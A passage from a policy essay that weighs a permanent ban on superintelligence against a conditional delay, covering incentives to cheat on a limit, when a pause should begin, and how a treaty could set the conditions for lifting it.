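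A limit also gives countries a reason to break it. While its rivals keep to the limit, a country can catch up and then take the lead with even a small secret project. The countries that complied would then be worse off than if there had been no limit. Supporters can reply that the violator would be in as much danger as everyone else, because its superintelligence would be uncontrolled. Only governments that fear losing control will find this convincing. Much therefore depends on whether Chinese and American leaders both come to fear this, whatever they think of each other.

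### A delay or a permanent stop

The arguments against stopping apply most strongly to a permanent ban, which Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence itself. The world would give up the possible benefits for ever, and governments would have to enforce the ban for ever. If a ban had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. A permanent ban makes most sense to someone who thinks nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, or that people should never share the world with one.

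A conditional delay needs to last only until safety research has succeeded. The Statement on Superintelligence and the MIRI draft both propose this kind of delay, and the MIRI draft suggests possible conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need good controls on misuse, and a cautious project would make the first attempt under global monitoring. Even Bostrom's argument against a ban supports a delay of several years if the risk is high and research is reducing it.

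Supporters of a delay disagree about when it should start. Bostrom would pause at the end of development, when researchers could study the actual system they were worried about. Scher and colleagues would stop well before that, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and because inspectors can check training more easily than use. Researchers would probably learn more from a late pause, but it would come when the leading company had the most to gain by continuing and when AI could do much of the remaining work.

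Someone would then have to decide that the conditions for ending the halt had been met. Officials would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a cure, so they might never approve anything, and the halt would become permanent without anyone choosing that. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars committed would press for approval as soon as the evidence looked plausible. A treaty could guard against both problems by specifying in advance what evidence would be enough and by requiring governments to vote at fixed intervals on whether to renew the halt. Both superpowers would have to accept the same evidence, so their scientists would need to start working together on safety long before either government was ready to build superintelligence.
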